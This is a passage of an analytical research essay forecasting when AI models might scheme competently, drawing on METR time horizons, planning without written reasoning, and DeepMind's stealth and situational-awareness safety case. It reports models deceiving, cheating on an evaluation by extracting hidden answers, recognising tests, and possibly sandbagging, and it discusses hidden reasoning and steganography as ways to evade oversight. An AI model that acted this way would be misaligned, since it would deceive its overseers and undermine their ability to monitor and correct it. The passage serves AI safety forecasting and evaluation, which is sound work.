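Deception rates also vary within a single model, even though its general capability stays the same. Claude Opus 5 deceived 58.7% of the time in tool-use tasks that gave it one reason to do so. When the tasks combined four reasons, its deception rate fell to 19.3% and its refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%, perhaps because the combination made the purpose of the task more obvious. The correlations from 2024 between unsafe behaviour and capability may likewise depend on test conditions. A capability index alone gives forecasters little basis for predicting whether the next model will deceive more or less often.

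## Planning with written reasoning and without it

Researchers have tested planning for longer than the other scheming-relevant capabilities. The best-known tests let a model write out its reasoning. But a model scheming against overseers who read its reasoning would have to plan without writing the plan down. Models are much worse at that, and they are improving at it more slowly.

### How METR measures a time horizon

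*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic check for success. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. Experts estimate the length of the remaining tasks. Each model attempts every task several times, with tools.

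The last step is a logistic curve like the one behind the ECI, but with the logarithm of the task's length in place of its difficulty:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.7, a model would succeed on about 80% of eight-minute tasks and 27% of four-hour ones.

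The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works on it, which is usually a fraction of the human time. It is also not a sharp limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

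METR's time-horizon measure plausibly captures planning, because METR doesn't count a series of short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. But Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Of these, only recovery from mistakes is clearly part of carrying out a plan. A horizon therefore measures the ability to complete long tasks, and planning is one part of that ability.

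### Growth, and the limits of the tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks. Five of them show the growth:

| Model | Time horizon (minutes) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

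Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. The new estimates put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, which is nearly the same, but at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Part of the recent speed comes from the choice of tasks. The old suite gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed.

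Estimates at the top of the scale are even less reliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that no task is longer than 30 hours and that fixing an error in the fit had lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite.

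Another example in the same note is that Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it drops to 50% success at a longer task length. Removing them lowered the horizon because so few long tasks were available to constrain the curve.

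In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. A month later, METR (2026) detected more cheating in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts, so the model's propensity to cheat made its ability harder to measure.

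*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November 2026. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

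These weaknesses matter for scheming because a schemer cannot automatically check a plan to mislead an overseer the way a programmer can check code by running it. It has to judge beforehand whether its story will be believed, and it may get only one attempt.

### How closely horizons follow the ECI

As the general-ability view would predict, a single capability number predicted time horizons well in the work of Ho and colleagues. Their fitted line converts a model's capability $C$, on the paper's original scale, into a horizon in minutes:

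$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to horizons of about 4 and 181 minutes. METR's January estimates were 3.5 and 214 minutes. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, doubling it about every four months.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that a gain of five points on the published scale corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months, or about 130 days. METR's own figure for models since 2023 is 131 days. Neither measurement is precise enough to expect so close a match, but the figures give little sign that horizons and the index have been growing at different rates.

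A statistician's post, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, found that time horizon tracks Anthropic's own version of the index, which adds the company's internal benchmarks, even more closely. A straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's tasks couldn't have confirmed the second prediction, since the longest takes 30 hours.

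Some of this agreement is built in. The paper by Ho and colleagues used METR's horizons as an outside check, but Epoch AI now lists them among the benchmarks that feed the ECI. Because the index has about 40 inputs, this overlap probably explains little of the agreement. The range of release dates and the shared content are bigger concerns, since METR's series goes back to 2019 and programming is a large part of both measures.

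Two abilities can both improve over the years without being linked, but we wouldn't expect unlinked abilities to speed up together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of trend to four measures and checked which best predicted later models. For both the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon, the best fit had one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast.

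The fourth measure, built from WeirdML, did not speed up. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the contrast suggests that horizons keep pace with the index because developers train models heavily on the kind of work that METR tests.

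Horizons also depend on the kind of work. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose software horizon is around two hours, has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the physical world. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, starting from different levels. A twelve-hour horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how elaborate a deception the same model could carry out, though the growth rate may carry over to deception better than the level does.

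### Why scheming may require planning without writing

METR's tests let a model write a chain of thought, the reasoning it sets down before an answer or between steps. Overseers can read this text, so a schemer needs what Balesni and colleagues call hidden reasoning. It has to plan without writing the plan down, which limits how much it can plan.

Writing out its reasoning helps a language model much as paper helps a person with long multiplication. The model produces each word by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each word of reasoning gives it another pass and a record of intermediate work to build on. A model that must answer immediately has to do all its work in the passes that produce the answer.

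*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al., 2026) estimates the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out their reasoning. It extends earlier research by Ryan Greenblatt, one of its co-authors. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, tool use, and safety-related topics such as reasoning about scheming. Instructions and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

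They then fitted the same kind of curve as Kwa and colleagues, using two measures of difficulty. The first is the time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks came with human times, and the researchers ran small trials to get times for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest from examples.

The second measure replaces human times with the number of tokens (words or word fragments) that o3-mini, a reasoning model, needed to solve each question. o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and the researchers used the token count of its shortest reasoning that led to a correct answer. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved. A model's token horizon is the number of o3-mini's reasoning tokens at which the model succeeds half the time without writing any reasoning itself.

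| | Human time | o3-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 |
| Doubling time | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95% interval | 167 to 691 days | 341 to 571 days |
| Projection for 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 |
| Projection for 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 |

So GPT-5.5, answering without written reasoning, is right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The doubling time stayed roughly the same when the researchers left out any one model or kept only questions with measured human times. The doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days across subject areas, so the no-CoT horizon is growing in all of them.

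Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction, whether a scenario looks like a test, or which of several visible options to take. They doubt it is enough for long-term planning, such as behaving well during training to keep a hidden goal, or colluding with other copies. On this view, present models could hide a quick judgement but not a long scheme. The researchers measured how much a model could do without showing its reasoning, and they don't claim that models are hiding their reasoning.

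### Two paces over two years

An ability with a doubling time of $d$ grows by a factor of $2^{T/d}$ over a period $T$. If the no-CoT horizon starts at 3 minutes and doubles every year, it would grow by a factor of 4 in two years, to 12 minutes. If the horizon with written reasoning starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of 64 in the same time, to 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks. The horizon with written reasoning would go from 240 times the no-CoT horizon to 3,840 times.

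The exact doubling times give a less tidy picture:

| Horizon | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning, 2019 onwards | 373 days | ×3.9 |
| With written reasoning, 2019 onwards | 196 days | ×13 |
| With written reasoning, 2023 onwards | 131 days | ×48 |
| With written reasoning, 2024 onwards | 89 days | about ×300 |

Much of the gap thus comes from comparing a seven-year average with a recent period of faster growth. Over the same period, from 2019 onwards, the written horizon grew 13-fold every two years, not 48-fold. The two growth rates could even be equal, since the interval for the no-CoT doubling time corresponds to 2-fold to 21-fold growth in two years, and the one METR gave for its original series corresponds to 10-fold to 23-fold.

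The evidence for the gap is stronger for recent models. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning. The ECI results also support this. Models that don't reason at length gained about six points a year, which at five points per doubling means a doubling every ten months. This is much closer to the yearly doubling of the no-CoT horizon than to the four-month doubling of the best reasoning models, although models that don't reason at length can still write out some working when a task calls for it.

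A forecaster could therefore use the ECI for both horizons, but would need a different conversion for each. At the ECI's recent growth of 14 points a year, the horizon with written reasoning doubles every five points and the no-CoT horizon roughly every 14. The no-CoT horizon has risen along with general capability over seven years, but in recent years it has grown much less per ECI point than the horizon with written reasoning.

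The training that produced reasoning models improved planning with written reasoning much more than planning without it, which is what one would expect if planning without writing needs its own training. This may count against the view that one general ability raises all the others. Someone who holds that view could plausibly reply that both kinds of planning use the same ability and that writing extends it, as it does for a good mathematician who is only moderately quick at mental arithmetic.

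The faster pace may also overstate progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 commentary by Naam, examines figures OpenAI has released on tasks inside the company. At an 80% success rate, the length of task its models could complete grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period, and these are one company's tasks, but real work lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's suite. Deceiving an overseer lacks them too, so a factor of 64 is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

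### Whether the minutes are comparable

The two horizons come from different tasks. METR gives a model hours of software work and the tools to do it, while the main no-CoT analysis uses questions with short answers. Running METR's tasks without written reasoning would make the horizons easier to compare, but a model that writes code can reason in the comments. When Ward and colleagues added longer answers and multi-step agentic tasks, the doubling time stayed roughly the same.

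The time horizon is also an uneven unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty varies with the time humans take, instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. They found that tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily above and below that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

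The no-CoT horizon lies within this flat stretch, at about 3 minutes now and a projected 25 minutes in 2030. If the pattern held for the questions Ward and colleagues used, a modest improvement could take models across the whole range well before 2030, and the longer horizon would reflect less progress than it seems to. The pattern may not hold, because Nguyen and Fithian studied software tasks. The token horizon is a useful check because it does not depend on human times, and its doubling time is similar and more precisely estimated.

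This problem affects METR's overall trend less. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, and the rescaled plot was almost identical to METR's chart.

The human times that Claude Opus 4.7 estimated are a smaller worry. If it guessed twice the true time for every question, all the horizons would double and the doubling time would not change. The trend would be wrong only if the proportional error varied with the time people need, for example if the model overestimated more on hard problems. The stable result on questions with measured times makes a large error of this kind unlikely.

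### How the slower pace could change

Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound. Models trained to reason at length may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once, and better prompting could bring out more of their ability. A model could also learn to disguise its reasoning as harmless text (steganography), in which case the no-CoT horizon would understate what it could plan in secret. However, some of the benchmark questions test recall, so part of the growth may come from models knowing more rather than reasoning better.

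A change in how developers build models could matter more than any of these. Current models must write out their intermediate results before they can spend more passes on a problem. A model that could instead feed its internal activations back through its layers many times, an idea known as neuralese, could work on a problem at length without leaving readable text. It might then plan almost as well without writing as other models do with it, and a trend fitted to earlier models would not predict this.

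The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is a precedent, because a forecast that extended the previous trend in METR's horizons would have been too low within months. The yearly doubling is a reasonable forecast as long as developers keep the present design. Ward and colleagues recommend that AI companies track the no-CoT horizon of their models, and their tests take little computing power to run. A developer that ran them on every new model, especially any with a new architecture, would find out about a jump before release.

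## What joint or separate movement implies for forecasts of competent scheming

A model that could plan a long deception without writing it down would still get caught if it mistook a test for real use. Competent scheming needs several abilities at once, and each presumably has a threshold, a level below which overseers would stop the scheme. In the same way, a restaurant can open only once it has a kitchen, a licence and a chef, and whichever comes last fixes the opening date. If ability $i$ passes its threshold at time $t_i$, competent scheming becomes possible at

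$$t^* = \max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_k)$$

This is a simplification. A strength in one ability can partly make up for a weakness in another. For instance, a model that is bad at recognising tests might behave well almost all the time to avoid being caught. The thresholds also depend on the overseers, since the same deceiver can do worse against a sharper audience, as in O'Gara's murder game. Better monitoring would therefore delay competent scheming, and giving models more freedom would bring it forward.

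### If all the abilities follow one index

If every ability follows the ECI, each threshold corresponds to an ECI value, and the highest of these values determines when competent scheming becomes possible. Suppose, as an invented example, that models have enough self-knowledge at an ECI of 170, enough test recognition at 174, enough strategic reasoning at 178 and enough planning at 182. The best model would then have to reach 182. With the frontier at 167 and rising by 15 points a year, roughly its recent pace, that would take one year.

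Real abilities would not follow the index exactly. If planning lagged by five ECI points, models would need an ECI of 187, and at 15 points a year the date would be four months later. Small random deviations also tend to delay the date, because it depends on the last ability to reach its threshold. If four abilities had the same threshold and each ran ahead or behind at random with a standard deviation of five points, the last would be about five points late on average.

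These delays are small compared with the uncertainty about the ECI at which scheming starts to succeed. No one has observed a competent schemer, so there is no data for estimating that threshold. A forecaster who could only place it between 182 and 212 would have a two-year range of dates, no matter how closely the abilities followed the index.

### If the abilities move separately

If the abilities move separately, competent scheming becomes possible only when the last one arrives. In another invented example, a planning horizon must double three times to reach its threshold. That takes one year if it doubles every four months and three years if it doubles every year. Planning with written reasoning has recently improved at about the first pace and planning without it at about the second, so the forecast could shift by two years depending on which kind a schemer needs.

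Errors about the threshold also matter more for an ability that improves slowly. If the threshold were four doublings away instead of three, the forecast date would move by four months for an ability that doubles every four months and by a year for one that doubles yearly. But the slowest-improving ability isn't always the last to reach its threshold. One that is a single doubling short and doubles yearly gets there in 12 months, while one that is six doublings short and doubles every four months takes 24.

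Whether abilities move together also affects the chance that all of them pass their thresholds. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three abilities a 50% chance of passing by some date (these numbers are also invented). If the abilities are independent, the chance that all three pass is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. If they move together, so that all of them pass or none does, the chance is 50%, which is four times as high even though the forecaster's estimate for each ability is the same.

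Intermediate cases are more realistic. If the uncertainties about the three abilities are normally distributed, with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, the joint chance is

$$P = \frac{1}{8} + \frac{3\arcsin\rho}{4\pi}$$

which gives 25% for a correlation of 0.5. It would be a mistake to use the 0.73 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks here. That figure describes how similarly two benchmarks rank models. The formula needs to know whether someone who expects one ability too early is likely to expect the others too early as well. Even abilities that developers train separately share some causes of delay, such as a shortage of computing power, so 12.5% is probably too low.

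How the abilities are connected matters less when one is clearly behind. If the three have chances of 90%, 60% and 20%, the chance of having all of them is 10.8% if they are independent and 20% if they move together, which is less than twice as high. In that case, learning more about the lagging ability is more useful than learning how the three are connected.

The same link determines how much warning one ability gives about another. In the example with three 50% chances, suppose two abilities have passed. The chance that the third has also passed is 100% if the abilities move together perfectly, 75% if their correlation is 0.5, and 50% if they are independent.

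### Google DeepMind's inability argument

If competent scheming needs several abilities, showing that a model lacks one of them rules it out. Researchers at Google DeepMind use this idea in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2026), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic situational awareness and an ability to get around oversight (stealth) that matches the top 5% of people.

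They base the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. Companies review their employees' code and monitor their security, and this has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If oversight of AI systems is at least as strong, a misaligned system would need similar skill. It would also need situational awareness to choose a strategy that works in its circumstances.

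The researchers wrote 11 tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In the stealth tests, they told the models which hidden objective to pursue. In the awareness tests, they gave the models a task without mentioning the restriction that stood in its way, because noticing it was a key part of the test. Both kinds of test measure ability rather than propensity. Each model made 50 attempts at each test. It passed an awareness test if it succeeded in at least 20% of attempts, and a stealth test if it did better than the top half of the people who tried it. The researchers would have preferred a comparison with the top 5%, but they had too few people.

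The safety case holds unless a model passes at least nine of the 11 awareness tests and at least four of the five stealth tests. Phuong and colleagues admit that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. They deliberately made the tests fairly easy, so that failing them would be strong evidence of inability, but passing them would not show that a model is dangerous.

They tested seven models. Some stealth results are missing, in one case because the model refused to take part.

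| Model | Awareness tests passed | Stealth tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 11 | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 11 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| OpenAI o1 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 11 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 4 |

The highest counts, 3 of 11 awareness tests and 2 of 5 stealth tests, are far below the thresholds, and the researchers conclude that these models could not cause severe harm by scheming. The missing results do not affect this, because no model would have passed more than two stealth tests even if it had passed every one for which it has no result. With different pass marks, the highest awareness count would have been between two and four, and the highest stealth count between one and three.

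The counts are less precise than they look. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed one awareness test with 18% success and passed another with 22%, a difference of about two attempts in 50. The researchers also optimised their prompts only for the Gemini models and reused them for the others, so the other models may be more capable than their results indicate. Some stealth tests had a human baseline of only five people.

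### Whether severe harm needs such skill

The argument also depends on severe harm requiring both abilities. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) doubt that severe harm requires stealth. Six people worked on their review for about a day a week over three months, with little input from Google DeepMind.

They give two examples of a single change that passed ordinary checks without skilled concealment and caused serious damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

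The second example is weaker than the first, because Barrett and colleagues count a financial loss as severe only above $1 billion. Both were also accidents. They show that ordinary checks can miss a harmful change, but not that a saboteur could reliably get one through and escape suspicion. A saboteur with ordinary skills might still need to succeed only once, especially if the change looked like an honest mistake.

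If competent scheming requires less stealth than Phuong and colleagues assume, it arrives earlier. How much earlier depends on how quickly stealth improves. For an ability that doubles every year, halving the required level brings the date forward by a year.

### What later Gemini models did on the tests

Google DeepMind has since run the tests on newer models. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests in November 2025. The model did not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro and often scored lower, although it scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two machine-learning research tasks.

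Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports a different pattern, in which stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's but the new model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. The best success rate on any of those tests among the seven models in the first study was 15%. Results on the other awareness tests were inconsistent, and the model did not reach Google DeepMind's threshold for an early alert.

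The third result is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card (August 2026). The model's stealth was again similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and its situational awareness was stronger. It could correctly tell when it was in a testing environment but could not get past the restrictions there.

Neither model card gives a pass count, so the size of these gains is unclear, but situational awareness improved twice over nine months while stealth stayed about the same. This is some of the clearest evidence that scheming-relevant abilities can move separately, and it comes from a single company using the same tests. However, four or five stealth tests can easily miss a small gain, and Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which makes the model reason for longer, so some of its improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

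### How long a lagging ability can reassure

Stealth now lags behind the other ability, and the inability argument increasingly depends on models lacking it. That is reassuring only while training cannot quickly improve stealth. In the earlier example, an ability that was three doublings short and doubled once a year arrived in three years. Suppose that after six months developers find a training method that makes it double every four months. The remaining 2.5 doublings then take ten months, so the ability arrives after 16 months instead of 36.

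The awareness results show that such jumps can happen. Every model in the first study had a success rate at or near zero on two of the three tests that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved, and Gemini 3 Pro had not solved any of them consistently three months earlier. An observer in November 2025 who extended the flat trend from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 Pro would have expected little change.

Phuong and colleagues apply their safety case to a tested model and its "immediate successors", without saying how many models or months that covers. In a related criticism, Barrett and colleagues argue that Google DeepMind is working to create many of the abilities whose absence the safety case relies on, because models are more useful when they understand their circumstances and have some of the skills behind stealth. They recommend that a safety case state which observations would make it invalid.

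A developer could also supply a missing ability without training. Phuong and colleagues found that models did much better on the awareness tests when told about the relevant features of their set-up. Giving a model full documentation of its working environment may therefore remove part of the gap the tests measured. This is less likely to work for stealth, because a description of the monitoring does not by itself give a model the skill to avoid it.

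Better test recognition also makes low stealth scores less reassuring, because a low score shows inability only if the model tried. Phuong and colleagues took no measures against sandbagging. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash can spot testing environments, an ability that a sandbagging model would need. In transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind found clear signs that the model knew it was in an artificial environment, but no case of deliberate underperformance. Checking transcripts for deliberate underperformance becomes more important as models get better at recognising tests, and harder if they get better at hiding that recognition.

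Like Google DeepMind, Anthropic (2025) relied partly on inability in a pilot risk report. It claimed that its models were weak at deception on complex tasks, but was not highly confident in how well it had brought out these abilities. It also argued that its models lacked consistent dangerous goals, a claim that better abilities alone would not refute.

### What a general index can tell a developer

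A rise in a general capability index does not by itself justify an alarm about scheming. Gemini 3 Pro improved on ordinary tasks but passed no more awareness tests than the best Gemini 2.5 model. An alarm about stealth and situational awareness based on that improvement would have been false, and if Google DeepMind had then learned to ignore such alarms, it would have been unprepared for Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later.

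A general capability index can't show that a model is safe either. In May 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.5 Flash without reporting new stealth or awareness results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) considered it unlikely that the model had reached a critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most generally capable model, had reached none, and the company's assessments had found no meaningful new capabilities in the Flash model that were relevant to severe risks.

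That conclusion may well be right, but its weak point is the assumption that one model is more capable than another overall. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test of coding in a terminal (76.2% to 70.3%) but trailed it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles (72.1% to 77.1%). The awareness tests require a model to work as an agent on a computer, which is much closer to the coding test than to the puzzles, so Gemini 3.5 Flash could have been ahead on them. In August, its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was ahead. This shows that a line of smaller models can overtake a larger one on a scheming-relevant ability within months, though it does not show that Gemini 3.5 Flash had already done so.

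A general index is useful for deciding when to test again. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind considers a new version's origin, size and general benchmark scores, among other things, when deciding whether it needs a full assessment. General scores are easy to obtain, so this is sensible as long as they are not the only trigger. A change in training method, or a new deployment that gives the model more access or more information about its overseers, should also lead to new tests even if the index has hardly moved.

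The framework also defines a Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. A model reaches it when Google DeepMind can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. Tracked levels cover lesser harms than the framework's critical levels. The framework defines alert thresholds, which warn that a model may reach a level before the next round of tests, only for critical levels. For tracked levels, it provides for early-warning tests to assess how close a model is to reaching them.

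The jump in awareness suggests how large a margin such an alert would need. Success on three tests went from unreliable to almost certain in three months. With a threshold of nine of 11, an alert at six would leave room for one more jump of the same size. Gemini 3.1 Pro would already be at six if it passed three new tests in addition to the three its predecessor had passed, but this is a guess because Google DeepMind does not give the count in the model card. Developers could remove the need for such guesses by publishing every model's success rate on every test, which would also show an ability rising before it produced any new passes.

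The margin matters because a developer needs time to replace one safety case with another. Phuong and colleagues distinguish three kinds: a model cannot scheme, it could scheme but control measures would prevent harm, or it could scheme but is trustworthy. When the first stops being true, the developer needs evidence for the second or third. If the lagging ability could arrive within months, the developer has to start collecting that evidence while the model still fails the tests.

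### Forecasting deception from the evaluation-awareness power law

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* offers a more direct forecast. Chaudhary and colleagues say that their power law linking a model's size to evaluation awareness "enables forecasting deceptive behavior in future larger models". This claim holds only if larger models carry a stronger internal signal that a prompt is a test, a stronger signal makes models better at acting on it, and models that act on it deceive more.

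Later studies dispute the first link, finding that the internal signal is nearly unrelated to how well models recognise tests when asked. Chaudhary and colleagues did not record deceptive behaviour, so they did not measure the third link. They could not forecast such behaviour from these data even if the power law held perfectly.

The signal's strength also varies when model size stays the same. Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, the formats that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The developers' default template gave a much stronger signal than the other two, but a law based on parameter count predicts the same strength for all three. The tenfold rise in mentions of alignment tests during o3's capability training suggests that training can matter too.

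Recognising a test can also affect behaviour in different ways. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models usually acted more safely when they correctly recognised a scenario as a test, but sometimes misbehaved because they recognised it. Better recognition could therefore lower the measured rate of misbehaviour. Whether this is deception depends on how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, which these experiments cannot show.

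The power law could help forecast at most one ability, and only if it holds for new models. To forecast deceptive behaviour, researchers would need to measure how models of different sizes behave when they classify a situation as a test and when they classify it as real. Researchers could start with records of real use, which they know were not tests.

### Ability does not settle propensity

Even a reliable date for competent scheming would mark only when a model could scheme successfully. The product that Balesni and colleagues use for the risk also includes the chance that a capable model would scheme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three abilities moving together have a 50% chance of arriving by some date, and that estimates of how likely a capable model is to scheme range from 1% to 40%. The chance that a model can and does scheme is then between 0.5% and 20%. That fortyfold range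 is much wider than the fourfold difference between independent abilities and abilities that move together.

Propensity can also change while ability stays the same. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models misbehaved in 2 to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the software agent running the scenarios was set to push them harder. Scheming-related reasoning was notably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5 models, yet Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the stealth and awareness tests.

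The assessment of Gemini 3 Pro combined evidence about propensity and ability. External testers found a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind nevertheless judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. This argument depends on the model's limited abilities, so Google DeepMind could not use it for a later model that had the same propensity but passed the stealth and situational awareness thresholds.

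Rates measured before that point may also be a poor guide to what happens after it. A model that expects to get caught has a reason to behave well, and it loses that reason once it can expect to succeed. Its developers would then need evidence about its goals, and the good behaviour of its less capable predecessors would provide little.
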